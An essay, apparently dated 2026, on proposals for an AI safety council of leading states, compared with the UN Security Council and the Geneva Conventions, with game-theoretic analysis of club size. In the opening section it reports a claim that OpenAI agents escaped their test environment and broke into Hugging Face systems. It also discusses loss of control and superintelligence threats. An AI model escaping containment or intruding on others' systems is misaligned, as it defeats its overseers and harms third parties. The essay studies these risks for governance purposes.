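# An AI safety "Security Council" of leading nations: whether it could work, and how it compares with the Geneva Conventions

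## The idea and its two models

An AI council is a proposed international body in which a small number of leading AI states would set shared safety rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and hold one another to them. There is no single official plan, and backers of the various proposals disagree about who should get a seat and how much power the body should have to give orders. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, supported one version in May 2026, a governance body led by the United States with China as a member. Others would rather start from the whole UN. In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN member states to explore a new institution under the UN framework. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)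 notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

Much of the case for such a body came up at a UN Security Council meeting on AI that France convened on 23 September 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, named three threats there: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave biological weapons as his example of misuse. Cyberattacks can involve misuse or loss of control. Clément Delangue, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told the meeting that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their testing environment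 and broken into his company's infrastructure (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*), which was both a cyberattack and a small loss of control.

A race between developers makes all of this worse. Testing a model takes time, and a company or country that holds a model back to test it can fall behind a rival that doesn't. Each then has a reason to cut testing short, even if all of them would prefer that everyone test properly. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's delegate warned of a race to the bottom at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. A council of rivals makes the most obvious sense for this danger, because no state can end a race by itself, whereas it can police at least some misuse at home. The idea suits concentration of power much less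 well, because a council of the few strongest AI states might add to it.

Frontier AI comes overwhelmingly from the United States and China. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN scientific panel estimated that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power (compute) in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15%. Compute is an imperfect measure, since a country can own many chips without training a remarkable model, but it is a decent guide to who could train the next very large one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, and Chinese models have won users around the world, partly on price. Middle powers, such as France, home of the developer Mistral AI, have influence and some AI capacity but no leading frontier AI industry. "Leading AI states" could mean two countries or a dozen, depending on where one draws the line.

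### The UN Security Council

The first model is the UN Security Council, which gives the idea its nickname. It has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they cannot be re-elected immediately. *Chapter V* of the Charter, the UN's founding treaty, sets out these rules. Its list of permanent members still includes the "Republic of China" and the "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics", whose seats the People's Republic of China and Russia now hold.

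Under Article 27, any nine votes are enough to decide a procedural matter. Every other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so one permanent member can veto a proposal that the other fourteen members support by voting no. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. The elected members have some weight too, because the permanent five cannot pass anything without at least four of the ten, and seven elected members can block a decision by withholding their votes.

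Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only from votes on settling disputes peacefully. A party can still vote on sanctions or the use of force, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. An AI council that copied the rule would face this problem at once, because the states with vetoes would be those whose AI companies the council most needed to restrain.

Unlike most international bodies, the UN Security Council can give orders, which all UN members agree to carry out under Article 25 of the UN Charter. Under Chapter VII, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can call on the parties to accept provisional measures while it decides what else to do. It can then decide on steps short of force, such as cutting economic relations, communications or diplomatic ties. If it considers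 these inadequate, it can turn to military action, including a blockade.

Article 2 of the UN Charter keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. That exception is important for AI because a company training a model in a data centre in its own country looks very much like a domestic matter. A new AI council outside the Charter would have neither Chapter VII's powers nor the exception, unless its members granted it something similar by treaty.

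An alternative to creating a new body is to use the UN Security Council, which first took up AI in July 2023 and has returned to it at least three times since. Shortly before that first session, Whitfield's *AI Safety and the UN Security Council* welcomed the attention but denied that the Council was the governance structure AI needs. After a debate in September 2025, at which states disagreed over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI, the Stimson Center, an American think tank, observed that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. Three of the five permanent members and the rest of the world together hold only a tenth of the compute. The Council's mandate is also limited to peace and security. A commentary in IPS Journal, *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, complained that this kept the social and economic effects of AI out of the September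 2026 meeting. That objection would matter less for an AI council that dealt only with frontier safety.

### The Geneva Conventions

The second model is the four Geneva Conventions, a set of treaties on the treatment of people in war. They are at the core of international humanitarian law, which limits how states and armed groups fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. A diplomatic conference drew up the conventions between 22 April and 12 August 1949, revising older texts and adding new ones, according to *The Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a summary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC is a neutral body based in Switzerland with a special role under the conventions.

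Each convention protects a different group, as the ICRC's *The Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols* (2010) explains. The first covers wounded and sick soldiers on land and the medical and religious personnel who care for them. The second does the same at sea and adds the shipwrecked. The third has 143 articles on the treatment of prisoners of war, including their labour and money, and requires their captors to release them without delay once active hostilities end. The fourth protects civilians, above all in occupied territory. It was the main innovation of 1949, since earlier Geneva treaties had dealt only with combatants, and it took the Second World War to change that. Common Article 3, which appears in all four conventions, extends minimum protections to civil wars by prohibiting murder, torture, hostage-taking and unfair trials, among other things.

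The conventions have been formally accepted by 196 states, including every UN member, and those states must obey them. By the ICRC's count, 74 states ratified in the 1950s and 48 in the 1960s, with another wave after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Deep hostility did not stop the great powers from ratifying early. The Soviet Union did so in 1954, the United States in 1955 and China in 1956, only a few years after American and Chinese troops had fought each other in Korea.

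The 1949 conventions left gaps, particularly on how armies conduct hostilities and how civilians are to be protected from the effects. In 1977 states adopted two Additional Protocols to fill them, Protocol I for international wars and Protocol II for civil wars. A third, from 2005, adds a protective emblem, the Red Crystal. According to the ICRC, the protocols supplement the conventions without replacing them. Fewer states have joined the protocols. The ICRC (2024) counted 174, 169 and 79 parties to the three in June 2024, and Andorra has since joined them all. The United States signed the first two but never ratified either. India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and Turkey are also outside Protocol I. So all states have accepted rules on how to treat people who are mostly out of the fight already, but fewer have accepted rules that further restrict how they may wage war. A rule on how a state may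 build its AI would probably also fall short of universal membership.

None of this law was written for frontier AI. States agree that international humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons, but few binding standards exist specifically for them, according to *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That agreement concerns weapons in armed conflict, and the conventions do not regulate a company that trains a dangerous model in peacetime. A "Geneva Convention for AI" would therefore have to be a new treaty that borrowed the form of the old ones.

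### An organ and a body of rules

The UN Security Council is a decision-making body whose members meet and vote, including on cases that nobody foresaw. The Geneva Conventions are standing rules that states drafted in advance, so an officer who takes a prisoner already has instructions and does not need to wait for a committee to meet.

No organ governs the conventions. The ICRC comes closest, but its powers are limited. It has the right to offer its services to the parties to a conflict, and it publishes long guides to what the treaties mean, which its page *The Geneva Conventions and their Commentaries* describes. It cannot make new rules or punish violations. Punishment is up to states, which must pursue those who commit the worst violations, known as "grave breaches", and try or extradite them whatever their nationality. Only states can join the conventions, but international humanitarian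 law binds every party to an armed conflict, including rebel groups (ICRC, 2017).

This lack of an organ is unusual. Multilateral treaties normally provide for a regular conference of their parties or a similar forum, and the ICRC (2015) called the Geneva Conventions an exception. Switzerland and the ICRC spent four years trying to fill the gap, proposing an annual meeting where states would voluntarily exchange good practice and report on themselves. Voeffray, a member of the negotiating team, complained in *Will new forum boost compliance with the rules of war?* that states had no place to meet and discuss the conventions' problems. States rejected even this modest proposal in December 2015, as the ICRC's *No agreement by States on mechanism to strengthen compliance* announced. The status of the Additional Protocols is still an item on the agenda of the UN General Assembly's legal committee.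 Twenty-six states sent in reports for the October 2026 discussion, and the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council among those listed in the United Nations' *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2026).

The line between an organ and a set of rules is a little blurred in practice. A treaty created the UN Security Council, so the organ itself rests on rules. Protocol I, in turn, provides for an International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, whose authority 76 states had accepted by June 2024, according to the ICRC. That commission investigates allegations but does not run the system.

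For AI, the two models differ first in speed. States wrote the original convention on wounded soldiers in 1864, revised it in 1906, 1929 and 1949, and added the first protocols in 1977. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN scientific panel found the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. A treaty that fixed a technical threshold, such as the amount of compute above which a developer must test a model, could be out of date before enough states had ratified it. A council could change the threshold at its next meeting. Some rules would stay relevant longer, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which Xinhua reports Amodei proposed as the sort of narrow agreement every country could support.

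One advantage of standing rules is that they don't require the parties to be on speaking terms. The Geneva Conventions are designed to apply between states that are at war with each other. A body whose main members must all agree is weakest when those members fall out, and if the United States and China are among them, its designers have to plan for that.

A state can therefore want one without the other. It might accept a short list of prohibitions but refuse to let any council interpret or extend them. Or it might want a private forum where rivals share warnings of AI incidents and settle cases as they arise, without fixed rules that constrain it. The 22 leaders of September 2026 wanted some of both, asking for common standards and an institution to set and verify them. The United States wanted neither. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reported that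 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that same week that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global governance structure.

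## Proposals for a small council of leading AI states

The detailed designs for an AI council come mostly from AI companies, academics and a research institute rather than from governments. They range from a forum that publishes safety standards to a treaty that would let its members bomb a data centre. Britain added its own plan in November 2026. Two proposals from 2023 already contained many of the ideas in these designs.

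### The ideas of 2023

Ian Bremmer, who heads the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI start-up Inflection, published "The AI Power Paradox" in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023. "The AI Power Paradox" proposed three arrangements rather than a single council. A scientific panel, like the UN's climate panel, would establish the facts. An arms-control track would aim to keep the United States and China out of an all-out AI race. A Geotechnology Stability Board, modeled on the board that coordinates financial regulators, would respond when AI caused a crisis across borders. AI companies would take part alongside governments because they already held much of the power over the technology.

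Some of what these proposals call for now exists, but nobody has set up the stability board. The UN has its scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs. American and Chinese officials held the first meeting of their AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, according to Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, and that November the two presidents affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

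*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a far more radical plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A single, heavily guarded facility would be the only place in the world allowed to train AI with more than a set amount of compute. Member states would impose a moratorium on such training everywhere else, mainly by ordering cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run over the limit. The United States and China could champion the project with a first group of supporters, and every other country could join.

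Members would share the facility's scientific results, such as medical breakthroughs, and later its economic gains if general-purpose systems ever proved safe enough. Non-members, and members who cheated, would face export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking machines. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the research, because each extra country with access increases the risk that a dangerous model will leak. They conceded that a monopoly laboratory might be slow and uninventive. They set aside the question of political feasibility and gave the consortium no voting rule.

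No government imposed the moratorium, and developers went on to train much larger models. But both parts of the plan, the shared laboratory and the ban on everyone else, have counterparts in later proposals.

### A shared laboratory for allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a shared laboratory that leaves out China. The paper, written at the University of Cambridge and posted online in July 2025, describes four institutions that countries could build up gradually:

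- national rules for very large training runs, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training)
- an International AI Agency to harmonise those national rules and check that countries follow them
- a Secure Chips Agreement, which would stop countries without a certified set of rules from importing the most advanced AI chips
- a partnership between the United States, its allies and Western AI companies to train frontier models together.

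The agency is modeled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets standards for civilian nuclear energy, inspects facilities and helps countries share the benefits. Belfield expected it to grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes and the international AI summits. China has attended the summits, so the agency could include rival states. The chips agreement would give the agency a way to enforce its rules, since a country that refused oversight would struggle to get chips.

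The partnership would include the United States and democratic allies such as Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, along with companies like Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Belfield models it on the programme that built the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States led while its allies paid a share and received different levels of access. Belfield admits that the programme is also notorious for delays and overspending. A joint project with China would, in Belfield's view, be "neither feasible nor desirable", given the military value of frontier AI and the danger of espionage.

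One reason for Washington to share with its allies is money. If past trends held, a frontier training run in 2030 might use 10²⁹ operations and draw five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, and would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The United States also needs things its allies own, above all Taiwan's chip factories and the Dutch machines inside them. Belfield also argues that sharing could reassure China. A Chinese government might fear that an American president would secretly use advanced AI to strike first. It would have less to fear from a project with many partners, because secretly persuading all of them would be hard. The partnership would also produce risk assessments and test results for its members, and could show redacted versions to Beijing.

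Belfield considered having the council decide by consensus, by one vote per state, or by votes weighted by financial contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. (The paper attributes the consensus model to the UN Security Council, which isn't quite right, since ten of its fifteen members have no veto.) All three options risked gridlock or the United States being outvoted, so the more likely outcome was that the United States would decide and consult the others. The allies' main protection would be the threat to leave.

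Belfield also ranked the partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. It came first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one author's judgements, but the last place for feasibility seems right. If the pilot went well, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to it. That would be close to MAGIC's monopoly, but only one side of the rivalry would hold it. Agreements with adversaries come in the fifth and final phase.

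### A treaty to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) instead proposes a ban and gives China a central role. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. Artificial superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The paper's draft treaty, with articles and commentary, would stop anyone from building it until it could be done safely, which might take decades.

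The Executive Council is the body in this draft that most resembles an AI council. Its first two members are the United States and China. It sets policy and the budget, appoints the head of a technical body, and approves inspections of suspicious sites. Every proactive decision needs consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The council may invite other countries to its debates and add members later, but Scher and colleagues deliberately left the list open. They recognised that the permanent members of the UN Security Council would join only if it suited their security and economic interests, so seats would have to be negotiated.

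Because treaties are slow, the proposal lets the head of the technical body immediately change the compute limits or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

The limits are severe. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model of early 2025. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be physically present for any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and approve it in writing. A French company training a medium-sized model in Paris would therefore need permission from the United States and China. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

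A cap on compute isn't enough by itself, because better algorithms can produce more capable AI with the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit in late 2026 would roughly match one that used three times as much compute a year earlier. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would make general AI more capable or more efficient to train. Scher and colleagues dislike banning research but see no alternative.

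Members would get some assurance that their rivals weren't secretly racing. They could keep using existing AI and developing narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. Non-members would be cut off from AI chips and the equipment to make them. The authors think the ban has to apply to everyone, because a Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and somebody else might catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese one.

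For violations, the Executive Council could demand extra monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Because the council decides by consensus and no article makes an accused member step aside, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The draft partly gets around this by letting any party with credible evidence take Protective Actions on its own, with the council reviewing them afterwards, so enforcement between the two countries would depend on what each is willing to do to the other.

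Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such a treaty and that the United States would have to give up its lead in AI. They suggest working towards it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Standards, with access as the reward

OpenAI's proposals are much milder and much less detailed. Chris Lehane, the company's vice president of global affairs, floated the first, the American-led body with China as a member, hours before President Trump was due to meet President Xi in Beijing in May 2026. It could resemble the IAEA, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Lehane suggested building it by connecting the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with other countries' AI safety institutes. Belfield had outlined much the same route for the International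 AI Agency. Lehane offered no voting rule or penalties, and White House officials had already indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed in July with an article in the Financial Times. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a forum in which government representatives, independent technical experts and others would set safety standards and assess the capabilities and dangers of AI systems. The forum would then make AI available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules". Altman also hoped it could restrain AI companies, whose commercial rivalry can lead to unsafe racing, and pointed to aviation safety, financial standards and the IAEA as models.

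The forum is a club whose members get something that outsiders don't. Reliable access to the best models in exchange for adopting some safety rules could be a good offer for a country with no frontier developer of its own. The offer gives the forum far less leverage over China, which already has capable models, and no obvious leverage over the United States, which would lead the forum.

It is also unclear who can promise this access. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, according to SiliconANGLE. A country that changed its laws to qualify for American AI would still depend on the US government continuing to allow access. Some members might reasonably want a treaty to guarantee it, but Altman did not propose one.

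### Amodei's essays

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written more about how fast AI should develop than about who should govern it. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could catch up. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

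The last step concerns an AI council. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, governments might start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons, and mandatory tests of powerful models before release. They might later agree a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own more capable successors. In a television interview around the same time, Amodei called an agreed limit on the speed of progress the most important long-term measure. He also said the "hardest dilemma" was that China or others might refuse to slow down while Western companies did so, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026).

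Amodei wants to negotiate with China and hold it back at the same time. The United States would keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and act against the copying of American models. Amodei thinks a wider American lead over three to five years would create room for both sides to negotiate limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) repeats this combination, welcomes a new hotline between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents, and rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Most of the essay concerns American legislation. The international proposals in these essays are a list of things for governments to agree on, and a council would be only one way to organise that agreement.

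### A larger table and a smaller one

Britain wants to use an existing group, the G20. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

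The G20 brings together 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its members include Russia, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, and this is the only plan here that would include Russia from the start. The leaders already meet every year, so the plan would not need a new forum. But the G20 adopts its declarations by consensus and cannot enforce them. The compact would probably be closer to a short set of shared principles than to an AI council, unless the members created a body to administer it. British legislation may also have to wait for the outcome, since Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

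Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, proposed something far smaller in September 2026, a permanent dialogue between only the American and Chinese governments. Senior officials would meet every quarter, preferably in Switzerland, to discuss dangers that neither country can handle alone, including AI-assisted pandemics and accidents involving nuclear command systems. They would look for narrow understandings and a way to warn each other in a crisis, but would not try to negotiate a common system of AI rules. Bishop drafted the plan with OpenAI's Astra model because he thought AI should have a say in a dialogue about AI. He was sceptical that the politics would allow the plan.

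| Design | Members | Mandate | Decision rule | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2023) | Possibly the US, China and a first group of supporters; open to all | Be the only developer of advanced AI | None given | Chip export controls on outsiders and cheats |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | The US, democratic allies and companies | Train frontier models together | US decides, allies consulted | None of its own; a separate agreement restricts chips |
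| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | US and China on the council; other states as parties | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Consensus, with a veto for each council member | Loss of hardware, sanctions, sabotage, force |
| OpenAI's body (May 2026) | US as leader, China, others | Safety standards | None given | None given |
| Altman's forum (July 2026) | US as leader; states and companies that follow the rules | Standards, risk analysis and access to AI | None given | Loss of access, by implication |
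| Amodei's third step (2026) | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Narrow bans and testing, later a speed limit | Agreement between governments | None given; chip controls on China stay |
| Bishop's dialogue (2026) | US and China | Reduce shared risks | Mutual agreement | None |
| Manchester Compact (planned for 2027) | G20, including Russia | Principles for human control of AI | Consensus, by G20 custom | None announced |

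### Where the designs conflict

The disagreement over China comes mostly from different views of what could go wrong. Scher and colleagues think that a superintelligence built with today's methods could kill everyone, no matter who built it. If they are right, a council without China leaves out one of the two countries most likely to cause the disaster, and the United States would gain nothing by winning the race. Belfield and Amodei also worry about losing control of AI, but they give more weight to which country wins the race and what its government would do with that power. They think an early agreement could be dangerous if it let China catch up.

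Their answer is to secure a lead and then negotiate. A country that is well ahead has more time to work on safety, but the other side still has to agree to a deal eventually. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington will therefore need to use threats to bring about a mutual one. OpenAI's formula, in which China is a member and the United States is in charge, faces the same difficulty. Beijing might accept that arrangement for a body that publishes testing standards, but it seems unlikely to accept it for one that could stop a Chinese training run.

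Taiwan makes the choice of members harder still. Its factories produce most of the world's AI chips, and China regards it as part of its territory. Belfield lists Taiwan among the allies in the partnership, and its inclusion would surely provoke China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could promise to follow the treaty and accept inspections without joining it, as it already does with nuclear safeguards. China could probably sign a treaty only on those terms.

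The other conflict is over whether development should continue. Most of the designs assume it will. Belfield would begin extra scrutiny at 10²⁶ operations, and expects that threshold to rise as models grow. The draft treaty's halt begins at 10²⁴, a hundred times lower. A run of the size Belfield foresaw for 2030 would be a hundred thousand times the treaty's limit. No threshold would satisfy both sides, because one wants to make large training runs safer and the other wants to prevent them. A speed limit on self-improvement falls between these positions, although Amodei presents it as a way to keep building.

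The plans overlap much more in their early steps. Almost any of them could include linking the national safety institutes, testing models before release, reporting incidents and banning AI help with biological weapons. A government could start on these steps without deciding whether it wanted an eventual halt. It would have to decide before giving a council power over training, because members who disagreed about the council's purpose would disagree about nearly every case.

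Several proposals come from people with money at stake. OpenAI sells the technology that Altman's forum would distribute, and the forum's rules would help determine who could buy it. Anthropic was preparing a public share offering when Amodei's first essay appeared, as The Indian Express pointed out. Measures to stop Chinese companies from cheaply copying American models may well be good for security, but they would also protect both companies from cheaper competition. Suleyman, who argues that companies deserve a place in governance, ran an AI company in 2023 and now leads Microsoft's AI division. Conjecture, the London start-up that published MAGIC, was trying to build the same more limited and controllable kind of AI that the consortium was meant to develop.

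These interests don't make the arguments wrong, and Anthropic would also lose something by slowing down. But the interests are a reason to look at what the companies leave out. Neither OpenAI proposal explains what would happen to an American developer that broke the rules. The companies' existing commitment in the United States is voluntary. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk signed a White House accord that promises outside audits and regular meetings to set standards, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. MAGIC and the draft treaty, the two most detailed plans for binding limits, would both stop private companies from training new frontier models.

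## How many states are enough

The proposed councils range from two members to the whole G20, and some governments would prefer an institution that includes every UN member. The choice is between a club, which limits membership and its benefits to a group of states, and a universal treaty, which is open to every state and meant to bind them all. That choice depends on how many states must hold back for restraint to be useful, and how long those states will remain the only ones able to build dangerous systems.

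### The smallest group that gains

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard treatment of the first problem in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He studied situations in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. He used k for the size of the smallest group whose members gain by restraining themselves even if nobody else does. Outsiders gain more than members, because they benefit from the members' restraint without restraining themselves.

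An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that each state gains 10 by racing to build frontier AI, and that each racing state imposes an expected loss of 6 on every state, itself included. The numbers are illustrative and measure nothing real. A state on its own will race, since it gains 10 and adds only 6 to its own losses. With two states, the results (A's first, then B's) are:

| | B holds back | B races |
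|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |
| A races | 4, −6 | −2, −2 |

If two states both hold back, each gives up 10 and saves 12. Both are better off by 2, so k is two. But either state would gain 4 more by cheating while the other keeps its word, so a penalty for cheating must exceed 4 to remove the temptation.

Suppose there are eight more states that race regardless. If all ten race, each ends up with −50. If the original two hold back, they end up with −48 each, still an improvement of 2. The eight outsiders end up with −38 each, a gain of 12, without holding back themselves.

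The pair gains no matter how many states stay outside, but only because each racer in the example adds the same amount of harm. In Schelling's whaling case, by contrast, if enough ships hunt without limit, whalers who limit their catch gain nothing by it, however many of them there are. Some AI dangers could be like that. Suppose that every state loses 12 as soon as any one state races, and that further racers add no more harm. A partial club is then useless to its members, because two states that hold back while a third races lose 12 each, when they could have raced too and lost only 2 each.

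One advantage of the all-or-nothing case, though, is that the last state has no reason to cheat once everyone else holds back, since it gets −2 by racing and 0 by holding back too. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, call the smallest group that can tip everyone else into a better outcome the "minimum critical coalition". With three states, two firmly committed states are enough to tip the third, provided it believes their commitment and agrees about the danger. A government that puts the loss at 5 rather than 12 will race anyway.

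Cyberattacks and much ordinary misuse probably resemble the first version of the example, since fewer careless developers means fewer incidents. A superintelligence that escaped human control would resemble the second. The worse the danger a council is meant to prevent, the more important it is to include every state capable of causing it.

### Faster bargains and deeper rules

Small groups also bargain more easily. Two states have one relationship to manage, ten have 45, and the UN's 193 members have more than 18,000. Large conferences can move quickly when someone has prepared a text, as the 1949 Geneva conference did, but they give many more governments the chance to object. Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* cites a 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons that only stressed the need to understand and address the problem. Five states, including India and Russia, still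 voted against it, and eight, including China, abstained.

A larger group can also reach agreement by agreeing on very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, give the example of a plan to clean up the Mediterranean, which achieved consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased. They measure an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Other scholars had observed that states obey most treaties with hardly any enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that states comply so readily because most treaties require little of them.

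Their model explains why deeper rules are harder to keep. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and promise to cut them. As the promised cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the deal, so the punishment has to last longer. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a cut of 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%.

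Downs and colleagues suggest that one way to get deeper rules is to admit only states that will rarely need to break them. Those members can then set a higher standard and enforce it. But the researchers say they do not know whether states have to choose between a large membership and a deep agreement.

Their suggestion also fits AI rather badly. They would choose members for reliability, whereas an AI council would choose the most capable states, which have the most to gain from racing. A small council would make it easier for members to bargain and to watch one another, but it would not reduce the temptation, which in the example is 4 for each member whether the club has two members or ten.

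### How concentrated frontier AI is

If compute is the measure, the group could be very small. The UN panel's figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose data end in early 2025. By then Germany, Japan and France, once strong in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares, according to the research group Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a newer estimate, from October 2026 and based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. The American share is growing and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same study (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

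Frontier training is even more concentrated. Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train frontier models. The number of models is slightly less concentrated. Stanford University's AI Index counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, as reported in La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*.

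Two states would therefore cover almost all frontier training today. They could not control the supply of chips alone, because they depend on Taiwan's factories and, according to La Nación, on specialised memory from the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung. A club that wanted to deny chips to rule-breakers would need these suppliers to cooperate, whether or not they had seats.

### How long a small club would cover the danger

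The American lead over China is much smaller in time than in chips. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a survey on a trading-news website, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States is about six and a half months ahead. Its roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute should put it 13 months ahead, but Chinese developers close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

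Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with the hardware can run them. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and soon published its weights. If a Chinese developer matches a dangerous American model after half a year and then publishes the weights, a club without China would have contained that danger for only half a year. The lag may be longer for some dangerous skills than for general ability, since American and British testers found K3 well behind the newest American models at cyberattacks.

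If China joins and a rule bars publishing dangerous weights, the next threat is a third country that trains a dangerous model itself. The compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds a year, according to a figure Scher and colleagues cite for their draft treaty. The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If both trends continue, a country that keeps its share of the world's compute will see its stock grow roughly tenfold a year relative to the amount needed for any fixed level of ability. If chip controls froze its stock, only better algorithms would bring it closer to that level.

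| Outsider's compute when the club trains the first dangerous system | Years to match it if the outsider keeps its share of world compute | Years to match it if its stock is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of what the system needed | 1 | 2 |
| A hundredth | 2 | 4 |
| A thousandth | 3 | 6 |

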